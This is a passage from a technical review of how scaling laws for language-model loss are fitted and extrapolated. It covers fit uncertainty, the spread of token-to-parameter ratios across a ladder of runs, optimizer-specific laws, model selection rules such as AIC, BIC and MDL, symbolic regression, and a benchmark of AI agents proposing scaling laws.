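| 10% | ±0.023 |
| 100% | ±0.071 |
| 135% | ±0.083 |

The range in the last row is as wide as a 90% confidence interval. A tolerance of 1% makes the forecast here look almost twelve times as precise as it is. With 100 runs, the tolerance that corresponds to a 90% interval falls to about 3%, because the same small increase in error per run adds up to much stronger evidence against a fit over more runs.

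The real ladders have 81 to 149 runs, so by the same reasoning a tolerance of roughly 2% to 4% would be comparable with a 90% interval, although the Huber objective makes the comparison inexact. A fit with an error 2% above the lowest is still quite plausible, but one 180% above it is not, so a range that includes such fits is wider than the data justify. The published factors are good evidence that a standard fitting program could have returned a very different forecast, but weaker evidence that the runs are insufficient to distinguish between those forecasts.

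Mlodozeniec and Frei also treat the measured losses as fixed. Each loss comes from a single training run, and repeating the runs would give slightly different losses and a different set of good fits. A bootstrap varies the data but keeps only the best fit to each resample, so neither method accounts for both the noise in the losses and the range of fits that match them about equally well.

A reported forecast can be accurate even when fits of nearly equal quality give a wide range of forecasts. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the Delphi models, reports a forecast that the team registered before training its largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of its final loss, even though the Delphi ladder is one of the four on which extreme fits differed at least 14-fold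 in compute.

The search covers only one family of laws, which is the more serious limitation. The synthetic ladder, whose true law is known, shows the problem. Its losses came from a power law with no floor and a break at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, where the exponent falls from 0.474 to 0.331. The true loss at 3 × 10²³ operations is about 0.045, but the certified range starts at 0.120, so even the lowest forecast among the near-optimal fits is 2.7 times the true loss. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the predictions of power laws with a floor, and the true law isn't one of them.

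In this case, the forecaster could have noticed the problem from the best fit's error, which implies that the curve misses the ten losses by about 6% on average. Noise of 2% alone would produce average misses of about 1.6%. The large misses also help explain why different curves fit almost equally well. The Huber objective penalizes large misses only in proportion to their size, so a curve can move closer to some points and further from others with almost no change in total error.

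Zhao and Ren recommend checking the residuals for trends before using a fit to plan a larger run, since a trend can reveal a changing slope or floor. That check would probably have revealed the break here, because it lies inside the ladder with several runs on each side.

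## Which training runs make a forecast more reliable?

When many fits match the existing runs almost equally well, a forecaster can sometimes rule some of them out by training different runs. For a law that depends on both parameters and data, an important choice is how many tokens to give each model. Developers often use the same number of tokens per parameter throughout the ladder, typically about 20, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that ratio close to optimal. But parameters and data then always grow together, so the forecaster can't separate their effects.

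### What a single ratio hides

If every run has D = kN, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

When the two exponents are equal, both terms fall at the same rate and merge into one:

L = E + ψ·N^(−α), where ψ = A + B·k^(−α)

A ladder with at least three model sizes can determine the three constants in this reduced law. The ladder can't determine A and B separately, because any A between 0 and ψ, paired with the right B, gives exactly the same losses.

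For example, the artificial law from the first section has a floor of 1.69, A = B = 400 and both exponents equal to 0.31. At 20 tokens per parameter, its ψ is about 558. A second law with A = 100 and B ≈ 1,159 has the same ψ at that ratio.

| Forecast | A = 400, B = 400 | A = 100, B = 1,159 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter | 2.595 | 2.595 |
| Loss of the same model at 200 tokens per parameter | 2.464 | 2.216 |
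| Best ratio of tokens to parameters | 1 | about 2,700 |

More runs at 20 tokens per parameter would never distinguish these laws, even without noise. The reduced law still supports forecasts for larger models at the same ratio, which is enough to compare two recipes at that ratio. It can't forecast the best split of a compute budget, or the loss of a small model trained for much longer than usual.

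Fitted exponents usually differ a little, so runs at a single ratio of training tokens to parameters provide some information about A and B, but very little. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, a 15-fold increase in model size changes the relative size of the two terms by only 18%, and that small change is the only basis for estimating the two coefficients separately.

The same similarity makes the reduced law a good approximation at the ratio where it was fitted. If the original Chinchilla constants are true and the forecaster knows the floor, a single power law drawn through the excess losses at 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ parameters underestimates the excess at 10¹² parameters by 1.5%, or only 0.0015 in loss.

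### How much spread is enough

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out how badly a single ratio constrains the fit. Suppose the forecaster raises A by a small amount δ and lowers B by k^β·δ. With ε = α − β, the predicted loss of each run changes by

δ·N^(−α)·(1 − N^ε) ≈ −δ·ε·ln N·N^(−α)

The change is proportional to the gap ε between the exponents, so the squared error rises only as ε². The condition number for A and B therefore grows as 1/ε² as the gap shrinks. At a different ratio, the same shift in A and B changes the predicted loss by an amount that doesn't vanish with ε, so forecasts there can be badly wrong.

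For the Chinchilla exponents and the 14 model sizes in their experiments, the condition number for this pair is between 1,000 and 10,000. The conditioning is worse when the other three constants also vary. In numerical calculations, the condition number of the full fit grew as 1/ε⁶, and the confidence interval for A was about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ.

The published DataDecide suite contains only models trained at 100 tokens per parameter. Kricheli and colleagues report that a five-constant law in parameters (N) and training tokens (D) predicted the suite's targets at a billion parameters with a relative error of 231%, compared with 6.5% for a law in compute alone.

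Their remedy is to train at ratios that are far apart, and they give a test that a developer can run beforehand. For each ratio k, compute q = k^(−β) using a published value of β. To a first approximation, the condition number for A and B stays below a target κ if

variance of q ≥ (1 + average of q²)²/κ

With β = 0.28 and κ = 100, splitting the runs evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter gives a variance of 0.0151, above the threshold of 0.0123. Splitting them evenly between 20 and 100 gives only 0.0061, which is below the threshold. Using a single ratio is never enough, because the variance is zero.

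The test is only a first screen. In 432 two-ratio designs, the exact condition number ranged from 0.06 to 3.4 times the approximation, so Kricheli and colleagues recommend computing the exact number for the planned runs. For the ten model sizes they trained, ratios of 20 and 100 give an exact value of 80, which meets the target after all. The test also depends partly on units, because counting data in something other than tokens rescales B, which changes the condition number but not what the runs can determine.

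For a small budget, they recommend training the same model sizes at two ratios as far apart as practical, with an equal number of runs at each. Intermediate ratios usually reduce the variance of q, but they let the forecaster check whether the law fits between the two extremes.

### What the test finds in published ladders

Kricheli and colleagues screened 206 candidate papers and found 24 that fitted a two-variable law to runs whose ratios they could recover. At a target of 100, 11 designs passed and 13 failed, three of which had only one ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' ladder, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. Grids of runs at equal compute vary the ratio automatically, but where those runs are placed can cause separate errors, as the parabola tests showed.

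How many designs pass depends on several choices. If every design uses an exponent of 0.28 instead of its own published value, 14 pass and 10 fail. If the runs are weighted as the exact calculation requires, about 9 pass and 15 fail. Of the ten failing designs with several ratios, nine had condition numbers between 120 and 380, less than four times the target. The data in those ladders separate the effects of N and D weakly, but the fits aren't useless.

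The ladder of training runs for OLMo, a family of open models, fails the test, with ratios from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter and a condition number of about 210. Its forecasts of loss on benchmark tasks were still within 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained at 571 tokens per parameter, and within 6.6% for a 13-billion-parameter model trained at 385. Passing the test doesn't guarantee reliable estimates either. The Chinchilla runs pass, but a refit by Besiroglu and colleagues changed the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.366.

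### Twelve close ratios against a grid

To test the effect on real forecasts, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 language models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. One design used 12 ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, giving ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four scaling laws to each design's runs and compared the forecasts on the same held-out runs.

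| Measure | Close ratios | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained in the fitted runs | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Share of variation explained in held-out runs | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Typical error on held-out runs (root mean square) | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The grid gave the better forecast in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons, or 97.3%. Laws fitted to the closely spaced runs had a better fit but gave worse forecasts, because runs that all lie near one line have less variation to fit. The grid's advantage was smaller for held-out runs in the same narrow range of ratios as the closely spaced runs, where it gave the better forecast in 72% of comparisons.

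The 97.3% figure is less conclusive than it sounds. The 1,500 comparisons are 50 combinations of law, text and training epoch (a pass through the data), each fitted with 30 random seeds for the optimizer. They reuse the same training runs, so the percentage measures how consistently the grid does better when the fits are repeated, and doesn't account for noise between training runs. The grid still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. But the held-out models were only slightly larger than those in the fit, so the experiment mainly tests forecasts at new ratios rather than at much larger scale.

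The theory explains only part of the result. Kricheli and colleagues prove that varied ratios forecast better than a single ratio when the exponents are nearly equal, but they have not proved this for 12 close ratios. They attribute the poor forecasts from Kaplan's law to bias in the fitted law, since its condition number was the lowest of the three two-variable laws they compared. When they matched the number of runs and considered only narrow designs that failed the test, the Chinchilla law forecast better with varied designs in 68.5% of comparisons. On two specialized collections, it did about equally well with either design.

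They also reanalysed ten public releases, some with models of over a billion parameters. At a target of 100, varied subsets gave the better forecast in 47% of comparisons on the five releases of fully trained models, and in 50% on all ten. They then measured how much more spread one subset had than the other. On the five releases, the narrower subset's relative error rose by 40% (interval 24% to 52%) for each tenfold advantage the wider subset had in the test's ratio of variance to threshold. On all ten, it rose by 4% (interval −10% to 21%). They had changed the analysis plan six times, four of them after seeing earlier results, so even the stronger finding needs confirmation.

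Kricheli and colleagues state most of these limits themselves. Their own experiments used one architecture, English text, one training recipe and very small models, and measured only pretraining loss. They say the natural next step is a comparison with matched budgets at a billion parameters or more.

The choice of training runs can still greatly change the model size a developer chooses. On Wikipedia text, the closely spaced runs implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, where C is training compute, while the grid implied C^0.68. The grid's fit put the loss floor at zero, the lowest value allowed, so its exponent may be wrong too.

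### Separate laws for each optimizer

The same weakness affects comparisons between recipes. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They did over 250 runs and first fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each optimizer. To check stability, they left out one run at a time and refitted the law.

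For AdamW, this gave A = 4,966 ± 4,612 and α = 0.49 ± 0.03. The large uncertainty in A mostly reflects the small uncertainty in α. At 270 million parameters, near the middle of the range, raising α by 0.03 requires an A about 1.8 times as large to keep A/N^α the same. Because A and α shift together in this way, the fitted curve barely moves within the ladder. Comparing the exponents of two optimizers can therefore be misleading even when both curves fit well.

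The quoted uncertainties are also too small to use as standard errors, because leaving out one run changes the data very little. The usual correction multiplies the spread of the resulting estimates by √(m − 1), where m is the number of runs. For 20 runs, this factor is more than four.

Volkova and colleagues solve the problem by fitting fewer constants. They fit the full law for AdamW only, then keep its five constants and give each other optimizer two multipliers, one for N and one for D:

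L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

A ρ_D of 2 means that the optimizer does as well as AdamW would with twice the data. When fitted to models below a billion parameters and used to forecast one with 1.5 billion, this law had less than half the squared error of the separate fits.

The shared law fitted the existing runs less closely. In one family of models, its fitting error for the new optimizers was over 20 times that of the separate laws, yet it forecast better. Its weakness is that it assumes every optimizer has AdamW's exponents. In the simplified theory that Volkova and colleagues present, accelerating the optimizer changes the exponent. If that also happens in language models, the shared law would be misspecified, and its forecast error would grow with scale. Forecasting from models under a billion parameters to one with 1.5 billion covers too small a range to reveal this.

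### More runs or larger runs

Suppose a developer has the five-run ladder from the earlier synthetic example, with runs from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations and noise of 0.02 in each loss. The developer has enough compute for another 10²² operations, which could go to one run ten times larger than any so far or to nine more copies of the whole ladder.

| Ladder | Standard error of the loss forecast at 10²⁴ | Forecasts within 1% of the truth |
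|---|---|---|
| Original five runs | 0.051 | 29% |
| One extra run at 10²² | 0.030 | 47% |
| Nine extra copies of the ladder | 0.016 | 76% |

The small runs improve the forecast more here because the fitted family is correct and noise is the only source of error. If the family is wrong, repeating the small runs can't correct it, and the larger run helps more.

Evidence from real models also supports using several runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family they left out the largest model and forecast its loss from the others. Models closer in size to the target usually gave better forecasts, but the effect was neither strong nor consistent. For GPT-3, Gopher and OPT, the four smallest models were enough to forecast the loss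 to within 10% of its actual value. In the Pythia family, forecasts for a model 34 times larger were still reliable.

A single unusual run could spoil a forecast. Adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made the forecast worse even though it was nearer the target. Choshen and colleagues tried to find such runs by leaving out each model size and testing how well the others predicted it. But in 58% of cases, removing the model that was hardest to predict produced the worst possible forecast of the target, perhaps because that model held information the others lacked.

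"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation" calls five models a safe bet and recommends training different sizes rather than repeating one size, because each new size is also trained with a new random seed. Five is a minimum for practical forecasting. Fitting a law with five constants would use all five models and leave none to check the fit.

The best error they typically obtained was 4%. They consider this about as good as can be expected, because published results for identical models trained with different seeds vary by up to 3.5%, and developers seldom report improvements smaller than 4%. The laws were clearly useful, since assuming that the target would only match the best smaller model gave an average error of 18%. But a 4% error is large for some purposes. In the worked compute law, lowering the loss by 4% from its value at 10²¹ operations takes about three times as much compute.

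The 4% figure is not a general limit. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss varied by only about 0.02 between seeds, and the Marin forecast came within 0.2%. The collection by Choshen and colleagues mixes runs with different recipes, record-keeping and measurement methods, whereas a laboratory can control all of these within its own ladder of training runs.

### Using the whole training run

Each training run also produces losses at checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Choshen and colleagues found that including these losses gave much better forecasts than using only the end of training. They recommend dropping losses from the first 10 billion tokens, when the loss is often erratic. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, this reduced errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

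Intermediate checkpoints probably help partly because they vary the ratio of tokens to parameters. A model that finishes at 20 tokens per parameter passes through 5 and 10 on the way, so its checkpoints help separate the effect of model size (N) from that of data (D) without extra training runs. But checkpoints from one run share a seed, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand models. Losses from the middle of a run also have the learning-rate bias that Hoffmann and colleagues warned about.

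The evaluation may have hidden some of this bias, because Choshen and colleagues tested each law on the target model's checkpoints from the last 70% of training, and many of those checkpoints have the same problem. A developer who wants to predict only the final loss could see a smaller gain.

A developer can also start training the target model and extrapolate its loss curve. The model size N is then fixed, and only the effect of more data remains uncertain. Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable forecast could take up to 30% of the full run. By then the developer has spent much of the money the forecast was meant to save, though stopping a bad run would still save the rest.

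### Borrowing constants from another family

A developer with very few runs can take some constants from an existing scaling law. Choshen and colleagues fixed A and α at published values and fitted the remaining constants to checkpoints from a single model size. For OLMo, this predicted a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the errors were 37%, 25% and 15% when predicting from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The last of these was only a sixfold extrapolation, compared with sevenfold for OLMo, so a developer can't tell in advance how far to trust borrowed constants.

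Across all the families, three combinations of the five fitted constants accounted for 99.49% of their variation, and log A rose almost in a straight line with α. Choshen and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may need fewer constants than researchers assume. The runs of Volkova and colleagues suggest that the pattern may instead come from the fitting. If each ladder determines only A/N^α near its typical model size, then log A = constant + α·log N, which is also a straight line. The pattern therefore isn't good evidence that different families obey the same law.

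### Breaks beyond the largest run

Varying the ratio of tokens to parameters also extends the range of N or D without a very large run. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 10¹² tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a hundredth of what a 10-billion-parameter model needs for the same data. If parameters and data contribute separately to the loss, as in the Chinchilla law, a break in the data term below 10¹² tokens would also affect the small model, so the developer could find it long before the larger run.

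This doesn't work for a break that appears only when N and D are both large, or for one beyond the largest model and dataset in the ladder. Such a break can leave almost no trace in the runs below it, as the earlier example of a distant break showed, and then no choice of ratios, sizes, seeds or checkpoints can reveal it.

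## Can a selection rule find the right law among several?

Several laws often fit a finished ladder of training runs about equally well, and the forecaster must choose one. The closest fit is a poor guide, because a law with an extra constant always fits at least as well as the simpler law it contains. Pitt and Myung explain in *When a good fit can be bad* that choosing the best fit would be reasonable if measurements had no noise. But training losses are noisy, and a flexible law fits the noise along with the trend.

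### What each rule measures

The standard rules either penalize a law for the number of constants it fits or test it on runs left out of the fit, and they select the law with the lowest score. In the table, n is the number of runs, p is the number of fitted constants, and the misfit is −2 times the log-likelihood. If the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, the misfit is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ², plus a constant.

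| Rule | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike information criterion (AIC) | misfit + 2p | Error on new runs at similar scales |
| Corrected AIC (AICc) | AIC + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) | The same, for small ladders |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | misfit + p·ln n | Which candidate the runs make most probable |
| Cross-validation | Average error on runs left out in turn | Error at scales like those in the ladder |
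| Holding out the largest runs | Error on those runs | Error a short way beyond the fitted runs |

A law's constants are fitted partly to the noise in the runs, so the curve looks more accurate on those runs than it would on new ones. AIC offsets this on average by adding a penalty of 2p, where p is the number of fitted constants. It still accepts one unnecessary constant about 16% of the time, however many runs there are. BIC's penalty grows with the number of runs, so its rate of this error falls towards zero, but it is more likely than AIC to reject a constant whose effect is real but small.

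BIC can settle on the true law only if that law is among the candidates, so it gives no protection against misspecification.

AICc penalizes extra constants heavily when a ladder has few runs. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) uses it to choose among four laws fitted to seven data points. With seven points, AICc's total penalty is 7 for a law with two constants, 14 for three and 28 for four, compared with 4, 6 and 8 under AIC. The study still chose a law with a break for scaling with data and a law with a floor for scaling with model size. AICc is undefined for a law with three constants fitted to four runs, because its formula divides by zero.

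The result of cross-validation depends on which runs the forecaster leaves out. Leaving out a run from the middle of the ladder only tests interpolation. *Practical Scaling Laws* instead holds out all the runs with the largest datasets, about 10% of the total, so no dataset size appears in both the fit and the test. An average over held-out runs can also hide larger errors on some of them. When *Skaling* held out the 112 runs that used the most compute from one grid, the Chinchilla law's average error was about 2.3%, but 3.5% on the third of runs closest to the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

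AIC, AICc and BIC use a law's predictions only at the scales of the runs. If two laws have the same number of constants and agree at those scales, they get the same score, even if one forecasts twice the loss of the other at larger scales. Holding out the largest runs tests extrapolation, but usually by a much smaller factor than the forecast requires.

### Two laws and four runs

The two laws compared earlier show how often a rule can succeed on a small ladder. Suppose law B, L = 1.5 + 2.5·C^(−0.0912), is true, and there is one run at each of C = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Each log loss has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the loss. The forecaster knows the noise level and chooses between a pure power law with two constants and a power law with a floor, which has three. To first order in the noise, the calculation goes as follows:

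1. Without noise, the best-fitting pure power law misses each of law B's four log losses by about 0.0054, too low at the ends and too high in the middle.
2. The squares of these misses add up to 0.000118. Dividing by the noise variance, 0.0001, gives 1.18.
3. With noise, adding a floor lowers the misfit by about (Z + √1.18)², where Z is a standard normal variable. This is a noncentral chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom and a noncentrality of 1.18.
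4. AIC charges 2 for the extra constant, so it chooses the floor only when the misfit falls by more than 2. If the floor can't be negative, this requires Z to exceed 0.33, which happens in 37% of trials.

Allowing negative floors raises the figure only to 38%. The table shows results for other ladders and for BIC, and includes the trials in which law A, the pure power law, is true.

| Ladder | AIC finds the floor, B true | BIC finds the floor, B true | AIC adds a floor, A true | BIC adds a floor, A true |
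|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four runs, 1% noise | 37% | 46% | 8% | 12% |
| Four runs, 0.2% noise | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8% | 12% |
| One more run at C = 10,000, 1% noise | 73% | 78% | 8% | 10% |
| Six runs at each scale, 1% noise | 89% | 81% | 8% | 4% |

BIC is stricter than AIC only when there are at least eight runs, because its penalty per parameter is ln n, where n is the number of runs, while AIC's is 2. With four runs, BIC finds a real floor more often than AIC does, but it also adds an unnecessary one more often.

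The forecaster may not know the noise level either. Fitting three constants to four runs leaves one degree of freedom for estimating it, so the fit with a floor can look nearly perfect by chance. AIC then correctly selects the law with a floor in about 66% of trials when B is true, but wrongly selects it in about 28% of trials when A is true.

Choosing the right formula doesn't guarantee a good forecast. At 1% noise, AIC selects the formula with a floor only if the bend in the measured losses is at least 1.3 times the true bend, so the selected fits with a floor all exaggerate the bend. If the noise leaves the average height and slope of the losses unchanged, those fits forecast a loss of about 1.98 or more at C = 10⁹, where the true loss is 1.88, and the pure power law forecasts 1.41.

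Holding out the largest run doesn't help at this noise level, because the three-constant law must then be fitted to three runs, leaving no extra runs to average out the noise. With no limit on the floor, the three-constant law's typical error on the held-out run is about 4.3%, compared with 2.6% for the pure power law, so the test usually favours the wrong law. At 0.2% noise, the errors fall to about 0.9% and 1.9%, and the test favours the right one.

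### Near ties in scaling studies

Candidate laws in published scaling studies often have scores that are hard to tell apart. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compares several laws on 76 losses and chooses one with 18 constants. For 18 constants and 76 losses, the penalty is 48 under AICc and about 78 under BIC. The chosen law has the lowest AICc and BIC of the 18-constant candidates, but these all have the same penalty, so both rules pick the closest fit. The ranking of the laws changed when the researchers resampled the data. They state that their choice is not evidence that this form is uniquely correct.

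*EdgeBench* (2026) studies how AI agents' scores rise with experience on a task. Two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the probit (a cumulative normal curve), fit almost equally well, so the paper selects the logistic based on an argument about mechanism. The logistic curve's growth rate is proportional to y(1 − y), where y is the share of the maximum score already reached. In the paper's interpretation, y represents ability the agent can reuse, and 1 − y represents the room left for improvement.

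The choice between the probit and logistic curves matters mainly near the ceiling. When the two are matched in a common way, 15.9% of the score remains to be gained under the probit at one standard deviation above the midpoint, and 15.4% under the logistic. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.13% and 0.60%. A plausible mechanism is a good reason to prefer one curve, but the data that prompted the choice can't also confirm it.

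### When the wrong law forecasts better

*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the family of curves that best fits a whole learning curve once it is known from the family that best predicts the curve from its early part, and notes that the two may differ. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a power law with an added constant extrapolated best overall, although a logarithmic curve fitted best in one comparison across four datasets.

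A clear example comes from a program that discovers equations. Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, studied a system that proposes algebraic and logical identities, checks them on sample values, and adds those that pass to a growing set of rules. He recorded the number of rules after each round, or epoch, and tried to find the law of growth. On 213 short runs, AIC and BIC chose as follows:

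| Curve | Chosen by AIC | Chosen by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Stretched exponential | 49% | 41% |
| Linear | 22% | 28% |
| Power law | 16% | 22% |
| Log-normal | 13% | 9% |

No curve won a majority under either rule, and changing the rule changed the winner for some of the runs.

Rovai then extended five runs to 500 epochs and added a saturating law, a·t^k/(1 + μ·t^k), which follows a power law at first and then levels off. With 200 or more epochs of data, AIC chose the saturating law in all five runs. But when he fitted both laws to the first 100 epochs and forecast the next 400, the plain power law did better every time, with a typical error 1.8 to 22 times smaller.

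The first result uses data that a forecaster at epoch 100 wouldn't have, so AIC's choice at epoch 100 is a fairer test. It selected the saturating law in three runs, a stretched exponential in one and the power law in only one. AIC also assumes independent errors, but the rule counts are cumulative, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence. All five runs used the same kind of problem and nearly the same settings.

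Rovai's explanation is that the runs had barely begun to saturate. They ended with 912 to 1,210 rules, and saturation starts at roughly 900 to 1,700 rules under the fitted laws. Because the fits used only the first 100 epochs, the third constant was fitted to slight bends in the early data. The predicted curves therefore levelled off too soon, and the forecasts were too low.

The same trade-off applies to scaling laws. In the earlier five-run example, the true floor is 1.69, and a forecaster who fits all three constants has a typical error of 0.051 in the loss at 10²⁴ operations. Suppose another forecaster assumes a floor of 1.65 and fits only the other two constants. No law with that floor is the true one, and the forecasts are about 0.02 too low on average. But they vary by only about 0.007 from one ladder to the next, so the typical error is about 0.022, less than half the first forecaster's.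 Any assumed floor from about 1.60 to 1.77 would do at least as well as fitting the floor.

A wrong law can predict better than the right one when its bias is smaller than the noise it avoids. This advantage may not last as the extrapolation factor grows, because a pure power law's bias keeps growing if the true law has a floor.

Rovai also examined two libraries of computer-checked mathematics. For mathcomp, he used the number of recorded changes over 129 months. The stretched exponential had the best AIC (1,079, against 1,083 for the power law), but its forecast error was more than twice the power law's. The saturating law's forecast error was 67 times the power law's.

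One test used counts of new files in mathlib4 over 60 months. The saturating law, fitted to the first 30 months, forecast the next 30 with about a seventh of the power law's error. Yet when both laws were fitted to all 60 months, AIC strongly favoured the power law, because the optimizer had failed to find a good fit for the saturating law. A selection rule compares only the fits it is given, so it can reject the right law if the optimizer fits that law badly.

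### Many formulas and a known answer

Choosing the right law becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. Symbolic regression automatically searches through formulas built from operations such as addition, powers and logarithms. Researchers can test its selection rules on data generated from known formulas, as in the synthetic tests of scaling laws.

In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested selection rules on seven formulas, with 100 noisy data points for each. They used each rule to rank the true formula against 100 altered versions, all of which fitted the data better than it did. The table gives the true formula's average rank under each rule.

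| Rule | Average rank of the true formula | Best rank on any problem |
|---|---|---|
| Closest fit | 61.7 | 21 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 |
| AICc | 7.4 | 4 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 |
| Minimum description length (MDL) | 5.1 | 2 |

MDL scores a formula by the amount of information needed to write down the formula, its constants and the remaining errors. Unlike AIC and BIC, it penalizes the length of a formula as well as its constants, which helps when a search can try thousands of formulas. All four penalties did far better than choosing the closest fit, but none ranked the true formula first on any of the seven problems. The test was deliberately hard, because every competing formula had to fit the training data better than the true one. It also gave AIC and BIC the true noise level, and it measured errors only inside the range of the data.

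Fall and Gaba (2026), in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, tested extrapolation directly on 20 known one-variable targets from five families: polynomials, sines added to polynomials, ratios, exponentials with a linear term, and logarithms. For each target, they drew 50 noisy points with each of five seeds, which gave 100 runs. In each run, the search program PySR produced a short list of formulas, from simple ones that fit the data loosely to complicated ones that fit it closely. Fall and Gaba then applied different selection rules to the same list and scored each chosen formula on an adjacent range as wide as the training range.

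The score was R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average of the test values. Fall and Gaba counted a forecast as acceptable if its R² was above 0.5.

| Rule | Acceptable forecasts | R² above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PySR's default | 14% | 8% |
| Fall and Gaba's rule (DDEP) | 34% | 20% |
| BIC-like rule with extra penalties | 34% | 29% |
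| MDL | 35% | 30% |
| DDEP and MDL combined | 39% | not reported |

DDEP estimates the slope and curvature of the data at each end of the range and searches for formulas that match them. This uses information near where extrapolation begins, but it still assumes that the trend there indicates what comes next. DDEP did worst on oscillations too fast for the local estimate to capture.

The search often found a usable formula that the rules did not select. In 57 of the 100 runs, the list contained both an acceptable forecast and one less accurate than simply predicting the test average, yet MDL selected an acceptable forecast in only 35 of the 100 runs. In 22 runs, the list contained both an acceptable forecast and one with an R² below −10.

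Fall and Gaba included families likely to produce such lists, so the size of DDEP's gain over the default may not generalize. On 20 targets from SRBench, an established benchmark, both rules chose an acceptable formula in 60% of runs. At least 80% of the SRBench lists contained an acceptable formula.

### Language models that search for scaling laws

Lin and colleagues applied a similar search to scaling laws, using language models to propose the formulas. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier work. In the original benchmark, SLDBench, AI agents received completed training results from eight scenarios and had to propose a law. The earlier work also included an agent, SLDAgent, which searched over both formulas and fitting procedures. Its laws extrapolated better on those tasks than established laws written by people.

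Meng and colleagues extended the benchmark to 30 harder tasks from 14 sources, including language-model pretraining and vision models. They scored each law on hidden runs at larger scales. In one version, the agents received all the smaller runs at the start. In the other, they saw only a price list and chose which results to buy, with each price reflecting the cost of the original experiment. Eight agent systems tried every task three times in each version.

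| Outcome | All runs supplied | Agent buys runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median R², by system | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.57 |
| Attempts with R² above 0.9 | 19% | 8% |
| Attempts with R² above 0.5 | 72% | 46% |
| Attempts with R² of zero or less, or no score | 11% | 32% |

When the agents had all the data, every system's median score was well above the 0.46 scored by a standard power law fitted to the same runs. The comparison favours the agents, because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which that standard law did poorly. Even with all the data, about one attempt in nine either gave no usable answer or did no better than predicting the average of the hidden results.

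Forecasts were worse when agents had to buy data, mainly because of which runs they chose. In the 67 attempts where an agent bought every available run, its results were about as good as when it received the runs free. Most agents favoured cheap runs, which tend to be small. But spending more did not guarantee better forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median, 0.57, after typically spending 4% of the cost of all the runs.

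An untested assumption can ruin a scaling law, as happened when DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of 22 groups of vision models as their training data grew. It collected eight results from each of four groups that needed little compute and two early results from each of 14 others, then assumed that every group had the same exponent, 0.05. The law's R² was −10.8, and the 14 thinly sampled groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. One or two larger runs in those groups could have shown whether the exponent applied to them.

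Results also varied between attempts. For 20% to 47% of tasks, depending on the system, R² was positive on some attempts and negative on others. An agent might therefore produce a different law on another attempt, much as a fit might differ from another starting point. The benchmark uses real training runs, whose true law is unknown, so it can test how well a law forecasts but not whether an agent found the true one.

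### Crossing true laws with fitted laws

A more direct test of a selection rule is to generate data from each candidate law, fit all the candidates to each dataset, and count how often the rule picks the law that generated the data. *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* describes this procedure, called model recovery, as a fundamental part of good practice in computational modelling. The calculation for laws A and B above is a small example with two true laws and two fitted ones.

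The published test closest to the problem of changing regimes comes from psychology. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* simulated learning curves that followed either one power law or several in succession, then tested whether AIC, AICc and BIC could tell the two kinds apart.

| Rule | Found a break where there was none | Missed a real break |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 52% | 5% |
| AICc | 48% | 6% |
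| BIC | 0% | 48% |
| Modified AICc | 18% | 22% |

BIC never selected a break where there was none, but it missed nearly half of the real ones. AIC tended to do the opposite, selecting breaks that didn't exist. AIC and AICc still gave better predictions overall. On curves without a break, they predicted as well as a single power law, so the false breaks had little effect on accuracy. Missing a real break increased the error more. This result may not hold at large extrapolation factors, where a small error in the last exponent leads to a much larger prediction error.

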